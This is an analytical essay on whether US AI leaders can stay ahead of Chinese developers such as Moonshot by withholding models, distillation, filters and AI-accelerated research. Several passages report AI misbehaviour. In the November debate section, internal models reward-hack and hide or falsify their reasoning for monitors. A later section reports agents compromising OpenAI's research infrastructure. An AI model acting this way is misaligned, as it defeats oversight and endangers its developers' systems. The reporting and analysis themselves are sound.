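A second test found a smaller gap. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every model that Irregular knew of had scored zero. Closed models began to solve challenges in early 2026, so K3 reached that threshold within months of them. K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set, which requires finding new vulnerabilities in real software.

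### Forecasts of a Chinese match

K3 arrived earlier than many people expected. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026, Fortune) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027. Gordon went further and called K3 a "Mythos-level" model, but the cybersecurity results published a week later contradict that.

The ECI-based forecast used Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 as its target. The trend for all the best Chinese models reaches 161 in March 2027, with a 90% range from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. Moonshot's own, steeper trend reaches it on 23 December 2026. K3 fell short of the target, with a preliminary score of 155.5. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026), a paper on how models reason, later listed it at 157.4. So K3 didn't prove this forecast wrong.

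Raschka's figures put Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days behind the best public closed models when its weights came out on 4 November. That means no public closed model had scored as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index before about 1 September. Fable 5, the public sibling of Mythos Preview, was already on sale by then, so K3.1 Pro had apparently passed it. If so, a Chinese developer passed Fable 5 on that index about seven months after Mythos Preview was announced, and about eight months after Anthropic's staff are first known to have used it. But Fable 5 had been on sale for four months when K3.1 Pro came out, so Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on its outputs.

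### The accusation that Moonshot copied Fable

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. According to Quartz (2026), his post alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale, and that the platform switched quickly between several means of access to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US bars Chinese companies from buying, and had used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training.

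Kratsios called distillation legitimate for making smaller, more efficient models but unacceptable when companies do it covertly and on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) points out that this distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models in general. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of sanctions.

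CyberScoop noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that several AI experts called the charge political or reckless and argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Moonshot didn't answer Reuters's request for comment, but one of its employees, Randy Xian, mocked the accusation on X, writing that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. The AI researchers Nathan Lambert and Braden Hancock also argued that two weeks of access could not explain K3.

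China's commerce ministry issued a broader denial, flatly rejecting the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The second point, at least, is easy to support. Gordon mentions that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to write early training data for a model released the day before K3 came out.

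Xian makes a good argument against the claim that Moonshot made K3 out of Fable 5. It leaves out the three days in June, but 18 days are still far too few for pre-training. Thezvi gives early 2026 as the reported end of K3's training data, months before anyone could buy Fable 5. But Xian did not deny that Moonshot had used Fable 5's outputs, and the time available doesn't rule that out.

Collecting the text would have been easy. Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had about 640,000 exchanges a day with Claude in the spring. At that rate, 18 days would yield 11.5 million exchanges, about 14 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its small Qwen models.

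Moonshot would have had more trouble using so much text in time. According to a set of research notes on its technical report, titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot first fine-tuned the base model on examples, then used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist versions, each for a particular field and level of effort. It merged them by on-policy distillation, with its own specialists as the teachers. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, describes reinforcement learning in 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines where the model can run code.

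If Moonshot had added Fable 5's answers to the first stage in July, it would have had to repeat every later stage. It could more easily have used Fable 5 at the end, to grade K3's answers or supply a last round of examples. That might have refined K3 and even raised some scores, but most of K3's ability must have come from elsewhere.

### Other explanations for K3

Moonshot could have learned from older American models. Opus 4.8 had been on sale for seven weeks when K3 came out, and its predecessors for longer. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of collecting data from Claude. K3 shows some signs of Claude in its training. Thezvi quotes one user who found that K3 called itself Claude about one time in ten, and another who noticed that its reasoning, like Claude's, tends to end with decisions about formatting.

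None of this shows which Claude model wrote the text, and K3 may have learned some of it from the web. Thezvi thinks Moonshot distilled mostly from Fable 5, but given the dates, Moonshot more likely used older models for everything except the final adjustments.

Some people doubt that distillation matters so much. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, put K3's agentic coding level with the best public models of early 2026 and did not think distillation could explain it away. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, the company behind the web-page leaderboard, told The Information that K3 challenges the belief that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3 ranked ahead of Fable 5 on that leaderboard, which is some evidence against pure imitation but is compatible with imitation followed by a lot of reinforcement learning.

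Moonshot's chips and the size of its model are one explanation, because training a model as large as K3 takes a great deal of compute. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4, the next-largest open model. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot saw larger models as a neglected opportunity. Developers of open models had worked hard on reinforcement learning and long reasoning, but most had stayed at around a trillion parameters. An estimate based on a remark by the chief executive of Cursor, a coding company, puts Claude Opus 4.8 at about 1.5 trillion, so K3 may be nearly twice the size of Opus 4.8, which it beat on 30 benchmarks.

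Thezvi considers K3 roughly what one would expect from a Kimi model of that size. He also quotes an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that K3's pre-training is about eight months behind the leaders'. Its post-training seems closer. This would make sense if Moonshot had relied heavily on distillation in post-training, where it helps most, but had to pay for its own pre-training.

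Nobody has shown publicly that Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips. Moonshot trained K3 largely outside China, which fits part of Kratsios's account but doesn't show which chips it used or whether it broke the rules. If Moonshot's progress depended mainly on foreign chips, withholding Mythos Preview could hardly have slowed the company, but the chip rule of November 2026 might slow it.

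Moonshot's own methods are the best documented. The company says K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Kimi K2. Part of the gain comes from Attention Residuals, which let each layer of the network choose which earlier layers to draw on instead of adding them all equally. In Moonshot's experiments, this matched the standard design's performance with 20% less training compute, a 1.25-fold efficiency gain. If that held at K3's scale, the other changes would have to account for the remaining factor of two.

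One of those changes is Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory of the text so far instead of comparing every new token with all the earlier ones. Moonshot had already published both techniques. Along with the weights, it released parts of its infrastructure, including low-level code for attention and tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Other developers can therefore check some of the engineering, but the overall factor of 2.5 is still Moonshot's own estimate.

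Moonshot also used its own model. The company says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently chips run a model. Fable 5 is about as good at this work, but Moonshot could use K3 without waiting for it.

In a post that thezvi reproduces, the researcher Gavin Leech estimated the causes of what he considered K3's outsized benchmark gains. He attributed 15% to distillation from Claude, 10% to new ideas, 10% to a real improvement on unfamiliar tasks, and 65% to tuning for benchmarks, tuning for common uses, and cheating. These figures are guesses and cover only the outsized gains. Within the 15%, he gave just three points to imitating Claude's text and 12 to having leading models judge or grade other material. An older Claude model could probably have done much of that judging.

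Other Chinese developers soon got close to K3. *Reasoning is topologically simple* lists ECI scores of 155.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro (0813) and 155.1 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max (0902). If the labels in parentheses are dates, both companies were within about two points of K3 by early September. K3 therefore probably didn't owe its level mainly to something only Moonshot had, such as a secret distillation platform or servers in Thailand. But Anthropic has accused all three companies, or operators linked to them, of collecting data from Claude, so distillation could still be a shared cause.

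### Whether safeguards held back K3's hacking skills

Fable 5's classifiers may explain K3's weakness in cybersecurity. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's outputs, the data would contain plenty of programming and office work but few advanced attacks, because Anthropic blocks requests for them. The Decoder makes this argument and regards the test results as support for the accusation of distillation. If it's right, leaders could sell a model and still keep its most dangerous skills from followers.

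But the results in other subjects don't fit the explanation very well. K3 is also weak at FrontierMath's very hard mathematics problems, though safeguards don't stop anyone from asking Claude about mathematics. K3 did surprisingly well in biology, where Fable 5's safeguards are strict. Thezvi reports that K3 beat Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology, while Fable 5 refused most of the questions. If refusals had decided what K3 could learn, we would expect it to be strong in mathematics and weak in biology. These are only two comparisons, and Moonshot could have learned biology from less restricted models.

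Moonshot may have trained K3 less on cybersecurity. One commenter quoted by thezvi believes Zhipu did this with GLM-5.2, so that the model relies on its general coding ability. Moonshot named long programming jobs, office work and reasoning as its priorities, and published no cybersecurity scores. It also didn't train K3 to refuse cybersecurity work reliably, since K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the institutes' tests.

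K3 may also struggle with any task that is long and difficult enough. Irregular thinks the gap with the best closed models has less to do with knowledge of security than with staying reliable over many steps and recovering from setbacks. That would help explain why K3 could often carry out half of a network attack but seldom finish one, and it would also fit the poor FrontierMath results.

The lag in cybersecurity also predates Fable 5. The UK institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in this field, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 had got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. K3's shortfall seems to continue this pattern, and Anthropic's classifiers may have contributed to it. Moonshot could separate the causes by training K3 further, without any Claude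 outputs, on hacking tasks that a computer can check. If the model improved quickly, different priorities would explain the shortfall better than the classifiers would.

### What two months of withholding could change

Thezvi notes that K3's preliminary ECI score fell exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. Moonshot apparently lost nothing by not having Mythos Preview. But even a follower that depended heavily on releases would have lost very little in so short a time. Suppose again that the leaders' best released model normally improves by g = 15 points a year, and that a follower learns from it at rate s. If that model stops improving for t years, the follower's score ends up lower by

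g × [t − (1 − e^(−st)) / s]

From 7 April to 1 July, ignoring the three days in June, t is 0.23. The self-reliant follower, with s = 1, loses about 0.4 points, and the dependent follower, with s = 2.4, loses about 0.8. K3's preliminary score is far too uncertain to detect that 0.4-point difference. Even these small losses are overestimates, because the best public model improved during this period when Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May.

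Moonshot also never lacked released models for K3 to learn from. K3 scored between two OpenAI models on the ECI, both of which had been on sale for months, so its score doesn't measure how much progress Moonshot could make on its own. But K3 is evidence against the narrower claim that a follower needs the leader's newest outputs to stay about half a year behind. Moonshot kept that distance with at most 18 days' access to Fable 5 and, as far as anyone has shown, no access to Mythos Preview.

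The length of Moonshot's development cycle is another difficulty. The company has released a major model about every six months, so it must have settled much of K3's design and data before April. A shortage of good training material in the spring would have harmed K3's successor more than K3 itself. But Fable 5 was back on sale when Moonshot was preparing K3.1 Pro.

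## What leaders hold back and what pushes them to release

Two months without Mythos Preview was too short to set Moonshot back much. Leaders could withhold their next models for longer or permanently, or sell them but block the uses that help followers most. Anthropic tried several forms of withholding in 2026, but it also released a new version of its best public model every ten to twelve weeks.

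### Forms of withholding

*Model access for third parties*, the forum post from June 2026, lists five ways in which outsiders could end up with worse AI than a leader's own staff. The leader might never release its best models, release them late, block some uses, charge high prices or limit usage, or stop outsiders from training the model on their own tasks. The post focuses mainly on safety researchers, and it treats a model shared with only a few partners as unreleased because those researchers would seldom be among them.

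The table adapts the list to followers, with the most damaging form first. It omits limits on training the leader's model, which hardly affect a follower that trains its own.

| Form of withholding | What a follower still gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No release | News of results, and leaks | The Claude model behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Partners only | The same, plus anything partners pass on | Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
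| Delayed release | Full use of the model, but months late | GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months first |
| Some capabilities blocked | Everything except the blocked uses | Fable 5 |
| High prices or rate limits | As much as it can pay for or collect | No clear case among the leaders |

The best examples of unreleased models are those behind the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs, according to the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). Either company may still sell its model, so the releases could just be delayed.

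Anthropic has gradually widened access for partners. It gave Mythos 5 first to members of Project Glasswing, a programme it runs with the US government for defenders of important software. By November, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply to use the latest version, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A follower would struggle to collect much text through a partner, since Anthropic knows who the partners are. But each new partner adds an account that someone could steal or misuse.

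Some delay before release is normal. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as examples of models that companies apparently used internally first. The forum post predicts that public models will trail internal ones by three to six months, and that the lag will grow as governments become more involved. Companies might shorten it if they badly need revenue or can use AI to speed up safety testing. With Mythos, Anthropic took less than three months to go from considering no existing safeguards good enough to releasing a public version (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

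High prices would be a weak defence against distillation. Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). At that output price, the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to teach its small Qwen models would cost about $215,000. The 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have taken from Claude would cost about $5 million. Anthropic would have to charge many times more to make distillation unaffordable for a large follower, but in November it cut the prices to $8 and $40. Rate limits might slow followers down more, but followers can get around them by using many accounts.

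### Fable 5's limits on AI development

A leader can sell a model while limiting what it helps with, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The company released it in June with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and the development of frontier AI. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it worried about speeding up other developers who might not take equivalent precautions. The AI-development filter covers work such as building pre-training pipelines, spreading training across many machines and designing AI chips.

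Anthropic originally planned to weaken Fable 5's answers on AI development without telling users. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and Dean Ball called it "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic soon backed down and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff", as quoted in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Since 11 June, an Opus model has openly taken over when the filter blocks a request.

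The limit was still in force in September. Anthropic's developer documentation lists "frontier_llm" as a reason for refusing a request, alongside "reasoning_extraction", which covers attempts to obtain the model's hidden reasoning. According to its support pages, Anthropic charges customers even for requests that the AI-development, biology or distillation filters block before Claude responds. It does this to discourage coordinated attempts to get past the filters.

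The Next Web (2026) described the restrictions as a way to keep Chinese laboratories out of Anthropic's most powerful public model. They probably do more to stop rivals from getting research help from the model than to stop them from collecting its answers as training data. An engineer who asks Fable 5 to design a training pipeline reveals the purpose of the request, but a follower that asks it to fix thousands of ordinary programs looks much like any other software company, and the answers are useful for training. Anthropic has a separate filter for distillation, but it has to detect a pattern across many requests that may each look innocent.

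The AI-development filter also hinders people who aren't competitors. Someone from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, commented under the forum post that the organisation had no access to Fable without the filter. OpenAI did give METR, which does similar testing, access to GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for an evaluation before release.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse of Anthropic's policy. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he argued that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should be free to. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on an AI Futures Project blog, argues for a milder rule that would apply once models can do nearly all AI research. Companies would then release each model before using it for their own research. Under either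 rule, followers could use the best model for research at least as early as the leader. This would take away much of the leader's advantage, so leaders would probably follow such a rule only if a law required them to.

### The November debate

On 24 November, Mills reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Her account draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely.

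Their main worry was control. A model trained by reinforcement learning can earn its reward by cheating, and more capable models are better at this. Developers have relied on a model's written reasoning to catch cheating, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

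An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic had already delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company announced that it would keep future models in house, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only 15 days earlier. The report is good evidence that insiders take the option seriously, but it's not a reliable guide to what executives will decide.

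Anthropic's reply also points to a difficulty for the argument that withholding will end fast following, which assumes that leaders will use their withheld models for research. If a company can't control a model well enough to sell it, letting the model write training code is hardly safe. *Beware delaying public deployment* treats internal use as the more important danger, because a model with the wrong goals could pass them on to the successor it helps to build. A company that took this seriously would restrict its own researchers' use of the model too. It would then deny followers the model's outputs without gaining the faster research that was supposed to put it out of their reach.

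### Reasons to withhold

The best evidence about motives comes from 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025. They asked whether companies would release models that could substantially speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, including three who thought companies would differ. Of all 25 interviewees, 17 expected companies or governments to reserve more and more of these systems for themselves.

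The reasons people gave are more useful than the percentages, because the sample doesn't represent the whole field and the researchers used Claude to sort the answers into categories. They invited 182 people. Many of those who accepted had been found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal recommendations, so people who take rapid self-improvement seriously are probably overrepresented.

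Interviewees mentioned competitive advantage most often, in 12 interviews, and in six they raised the related worry that outsiders would copy the model or use it irresponsibly.

Scarce compute came up in ten. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute spent on AI research might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. If so, a company would have to charge customers more than ten times its computing costs before selling became the better use of its chips. But once a company's models are running all the promising experiments they usefully can, another $100,000 of compute will add much less to its research, and it makes sense to sell the rest.

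Fear of misuse is a stronger reason to block particular uses than to withhold a whole model. Anthropic has reported that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. It therefore passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and conceded that this left Fable 5 unfit for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic loses some customers this way, but far fewer than if it withheld the model. Releasing the model with these blocks also gives a follower almost everything it wants for training on ordinary office work and programming.

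Governments can override a company's decision to release or withhold a model. In seven of the interviews, people expected officials to stop companies from keeping research-capable models to themselves, and one imagined an FBI raid. In 2026 the US government instead restricted releases. It imposed export controls on Fable 5 and, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, kept GPT-5.6 from the public. Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocked the technique that had prompted the controls in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

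An order like the one on Fable 5 can hurt the leader too. That order covered foreign nationals, so it may have delayed Anthropic's internal use of the model. A longer order that applied only to sales would hurt followers more, because the leader could continue its research.

### Revenue, investors and rivals

The need for money is the clearest reason to keep selling. It came up in ten of the 25 interviews, as often as scarce compute did. One founder thought researchers overestimate the chance of secrecy because they think about superintelligence, while companies have to think about raising another $20 billion every year.

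Anthropic's finances support his argument. Fortune's November 2026 article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* reports that the company had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic needs far higher sales to meet those commitments, but its growth had slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third.

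The company also made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A shortage of chips therefore gives a leader a reason to withhold models, because serving fewer customers saves compute, but also a reason to sell access, because it needs revenue from customers to pay for its compute.

Anthropic doesn't necessarily have to sell its best model. The June forum post said the Mythos generation could plausibly be the last that almost anyone can buy, and put the chance at "maybe 10%". When a reader asked how companies would keep growing without releasing better models, the author suggested that existing models could spread to many more customers, and that companies could show investors their internal models privately, find other kinds of business, or get government money.

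The author also made a bolder prediction, that AI systems better than human AI researchers will more likely than not stay off general sale until companies have built superintelligence. The 10% is a guess about the next generation of models in general, not about whether leaders will withhold their best research systems. Neither prediction has been settled. Anthropic has put Fable 5.1 and 5.2 on sale since June, but both are upgrades of Fable 5, and the author suggested Claude 6 as the test.

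Competition makes it harder for a company to rely on revenue from old models. If it stops improving what it sells, its customers can move to a rival, and some may not come back. Leaders would be freer to hold back if their best public models were so far ahead that customers had no real alternative, or if faster research became worth more than what customers would pay.

### Selling finished work

A leader can avoid some of this conflict by keeping its best model in-house and selling what the model produces. For example, it could design a molecule for a pharmaceutical company and deliver only the result, instead of letting the company query the model freely. Mills describes this as one solution that some people see, with outsiders paying for products in business, science or mathematics.

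Anthropic already sells one such product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1. Only vetted users can work with the model directly, but any business on the company's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the product scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for people to review. Customers therefore get some of the model's skill at finding flaws but can't ask it to produce an attack.

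A follower that bought this kind of service could still use it to improve its own model within the service's field, though this would be slow and fairly expensive. Each patch is a worked solution to a real problem, and the follower could turn the vulnerability it fixes into a reinforcement learning task, with a test that fails before the repair and passes afterwards. Such tasks are valuable because reliable ones take a lot of work to build, as Microsoft AI's experience showed. The follower could also choose which programs to submit, targeting the things its own model does badly.

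The follower wouldn't see the model's reasoning, its failed attempts or the commands it ran, and couldn't ask for help with its own AI research. A service that returned the full record of a long project would leak far more than one that returned only a patch. The leader could also watch for customers who submitted thousands of unrelated programs, because a normal business mostly wants help with its own code.

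Selling only finished work gives up much of the appeal of a general-purpose model, because customers with access to the model find uses for it that its developer never planned. The company has to build a product for each field, learn what buyers want and perhaps compete with its former customers. That would be a slow way to earn the revenue that Anthropic's spending requires, although it might work well for a few very valuable kinds of research.

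### One seller is enough

Withholding a model denies followers a new teacher only if the other leaders withhold theirs too. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had an 80% chance of withholding their next model and decided independently. The chance that all three would withhold is 0.8³, or 51%, so followers would have a 49% chance of getting at least one new teacher. If xAI and Meta had equally good models and were just as likely to withhold them, the chance that all five would withhold would fall to 33%.

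Each company has to consider what the others will do. Suppose two leaders have equally good models, and each would earn $10 billion if both sold. If only one sold, it would earn $18 billion and the other nothing. If both withheld, each would keep a larger lead over the followers, worth, say, $15 billion. Both would be better off withholding than selling together, but if either expected the other to withhold, it could get $18 billion by selling.

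In this example, both companies would keep withholding without an agreement only if a lead over the followers were worth more than $18 billion to each. Even then, each would have to trust the other, because a company that withholds alone loses its sales while followers learn from its rival. The figures are invented and exclude the compute that a company frees up by not selling, which makes withholding somewhat more attractive. If AI greatly sped up research, a lead could become valuable enough for both companies to withhold.

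How much followers lose also depends on how far the best remaining seller trails the top leader. In the earlier illustration, both the self-reliant and the dependent follower trailed the best released model by four months. If the top leader stopped releasing models but another company three months behind it kept selling, those followers would eventually settle seven months behind the top leader. After that, they would fall further behind only if the seller did too, for instance because the top leader's internal models greatly sped up the leader's own research.

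Competing companies can't easily solve this by agreeing not to sell, since competition law generally forbids rivals from jointly restricting supply. Public proposals for cooperation have focused on slowing development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also argued for pacing frontier development. Such limits would slow the leaders, so they would tend to help followers even if they also delayed some releases.

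A government could make all the leading AI companies in its country withhold their models at once, which would solve the coordination problem there. This is the most likely way for followers to lose every American teacher model at the same time. It would not affect models available elsewhere, including the weights that Chinese companies publish, but the best followers could learn little new from those.

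### What disclosure laws would reveal

If leaders withhold their models, outsiders will need another way to find out how good they are. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a model has been used, including to develop other models. But neither specifies what companies should report or make public about internal deployments, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

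In Europe, it isn't settled whether the underlying law, the AI Act, applies to models that never leave the company. Pistillo finds arguments on both sides. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service, which could include internal use, but it exempts models built and used solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. A company that used a withheld model only to build its successor might claim one of these exemptions. *Beware delaying public deployment* raises the concern that such rules, which mostly apply when a company releases a model, delay public access without slowing internal use.

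Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report their internal models' scores on a few tests of AI research and programming, updated after every major new model or at least every 90 days. Companies would also disclose how long these models work without human direction and what share of internal AI use runs on them. Published scores would let outsiders estimate the true gap while the model was still secret.

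Followers would read the same reports, and details of how a leader divided its compute might reveal its research strategy or the start of a large new training run. Charnock and colleagues also warn that news of a big shift towards internal use could push competitors to automate their own research faster. They suggest giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted auditors and publishing only broad summaries, sometimes after a short delay.

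## Whether internal AI speeds research enough to outrun followers

A leader that stops releasing models but keeps its old pace widens its lead over followers fairly slowly. The lead would grow much faster if the company used its withheld models for research and each better model helped produce the next one sooner. Evidence of this effect from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the autumn of 2026 was mixed. An outside evaluator concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own work.

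### How a better model helps to build the next one

Researchers first hand part of their work to a model. It writes the code for an experiment, starts it, watches for faults and summarises the results, so the researchers can test more ideas in a month. The company builds the ideas that work into its next model, making it better than it would otherwise have been on the same chips. The new model can do longer and harder research tasks, so the researchers hand over more of their work. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, although researchers still direct it.

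Research won't necessarily keep accelerating, because the easy improvements run out. Suppose one year's AI improvements make research 50% faster, but the next equally large set takes 30% more work to find. That set arrives after 1.3 / 1.5 = 0.87 years, so progress speeds up. If the next set takes 70% more work, it arrives after 1.7 / 1.5 = 1.13 years, so progress slows down even though AI is helping more than before.

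Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 expected AI to take over research gradually. At first it would make people faster, but they would still have to check its work. Later it would handle parts of a project alone, and eventually it would run whole research cycles. At that point, one professor said, "the human will become the bottleneck", and companies would try to remove people from the process. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were.

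### What can slow it down

AI can make ideas much more plentiful without making chips more plentiful, and researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Software progress means better ways of building models. Labour is research work by people or AI, and compute here means only the chips that run experiments. If AI makes labour ten times as productive and the company adds no chips, software progress becomes 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast.

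Overall progress speeds up by less than software progress, because part of it comes from training models on more chips. If software accounts for half of all progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, it has to advance three times as fast to double the total (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Assuming that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, she calculates that AI must have multiplied researchers' labour by roughly four to nine.

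Training time is another limit, because the company can't use a new model for research until its pre-training run is well advanced. Better software can make the run more efficient, but companies tend to use the gain to train a bigger model. They can shorten the wait by using unfinished versions, as Moonshot did when an early version of K3 worked on its kernels, or by giving an existing model more reinforcement learning.

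People also still have to choose what to work on. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its coding agents wrote. As agents take over the easier work, the tasks they can't do take up more of the researchers' time and limit the pace of research.

Safety problems can slow a leader's research too. On 20 July OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. In August it moved its new Astra model to more secure research environments after signs that the model might have critical hacking skills. The computing power going to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models, but for a time they couldn't use as much of it on the company's best model.

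### Completed tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how its researchers use AI. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. A second OpenAI report in November, also called *Research acceleration*, put the median at $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

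The November report also estimated how often agents finished a researcher's task without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results, with tasks grouped by how long a person would need:

| Length of task for a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

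Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

These are estimates. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and left out sessions where the outcome was uncertain. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. They may avoid delegating the hardest parts of a project, or may delegate extra jobs that nobody would otherwise have done.

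Even a perfect count of completed tasks would not measure the pace of research. If researchers did only tasks of two to four hours, agents finished 46% of them instantly, and the rest took as long as before, the work would go 1 / (1 − 0.46) = 1.85 times as fast. Agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone, which could raise the figure. But agents take time to do their work, and a three-day experiment on a cluster still takes three days however quickly an agent wrote the code.

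In August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures how long the agents ran, not how much they discovered. OpenAI warned that such figures probably overstate the speedup in overall progress. It also ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since January 2025, but it had also gained far more computing power, so AI was only one possible cause.

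Denain of Epoch AI said on Lambert's podcast that the leaders' September figures were not very strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. He said part of the rise in spending on the coding agent Codex might reflect researchers switching from ChatGPT, which the figures may have left out. He spoke six weeks before outsiders published the first detailed look at the pace inside Anthropic.

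### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the pace of AI progress. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about as much work as two and a half full-time people. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they examined scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

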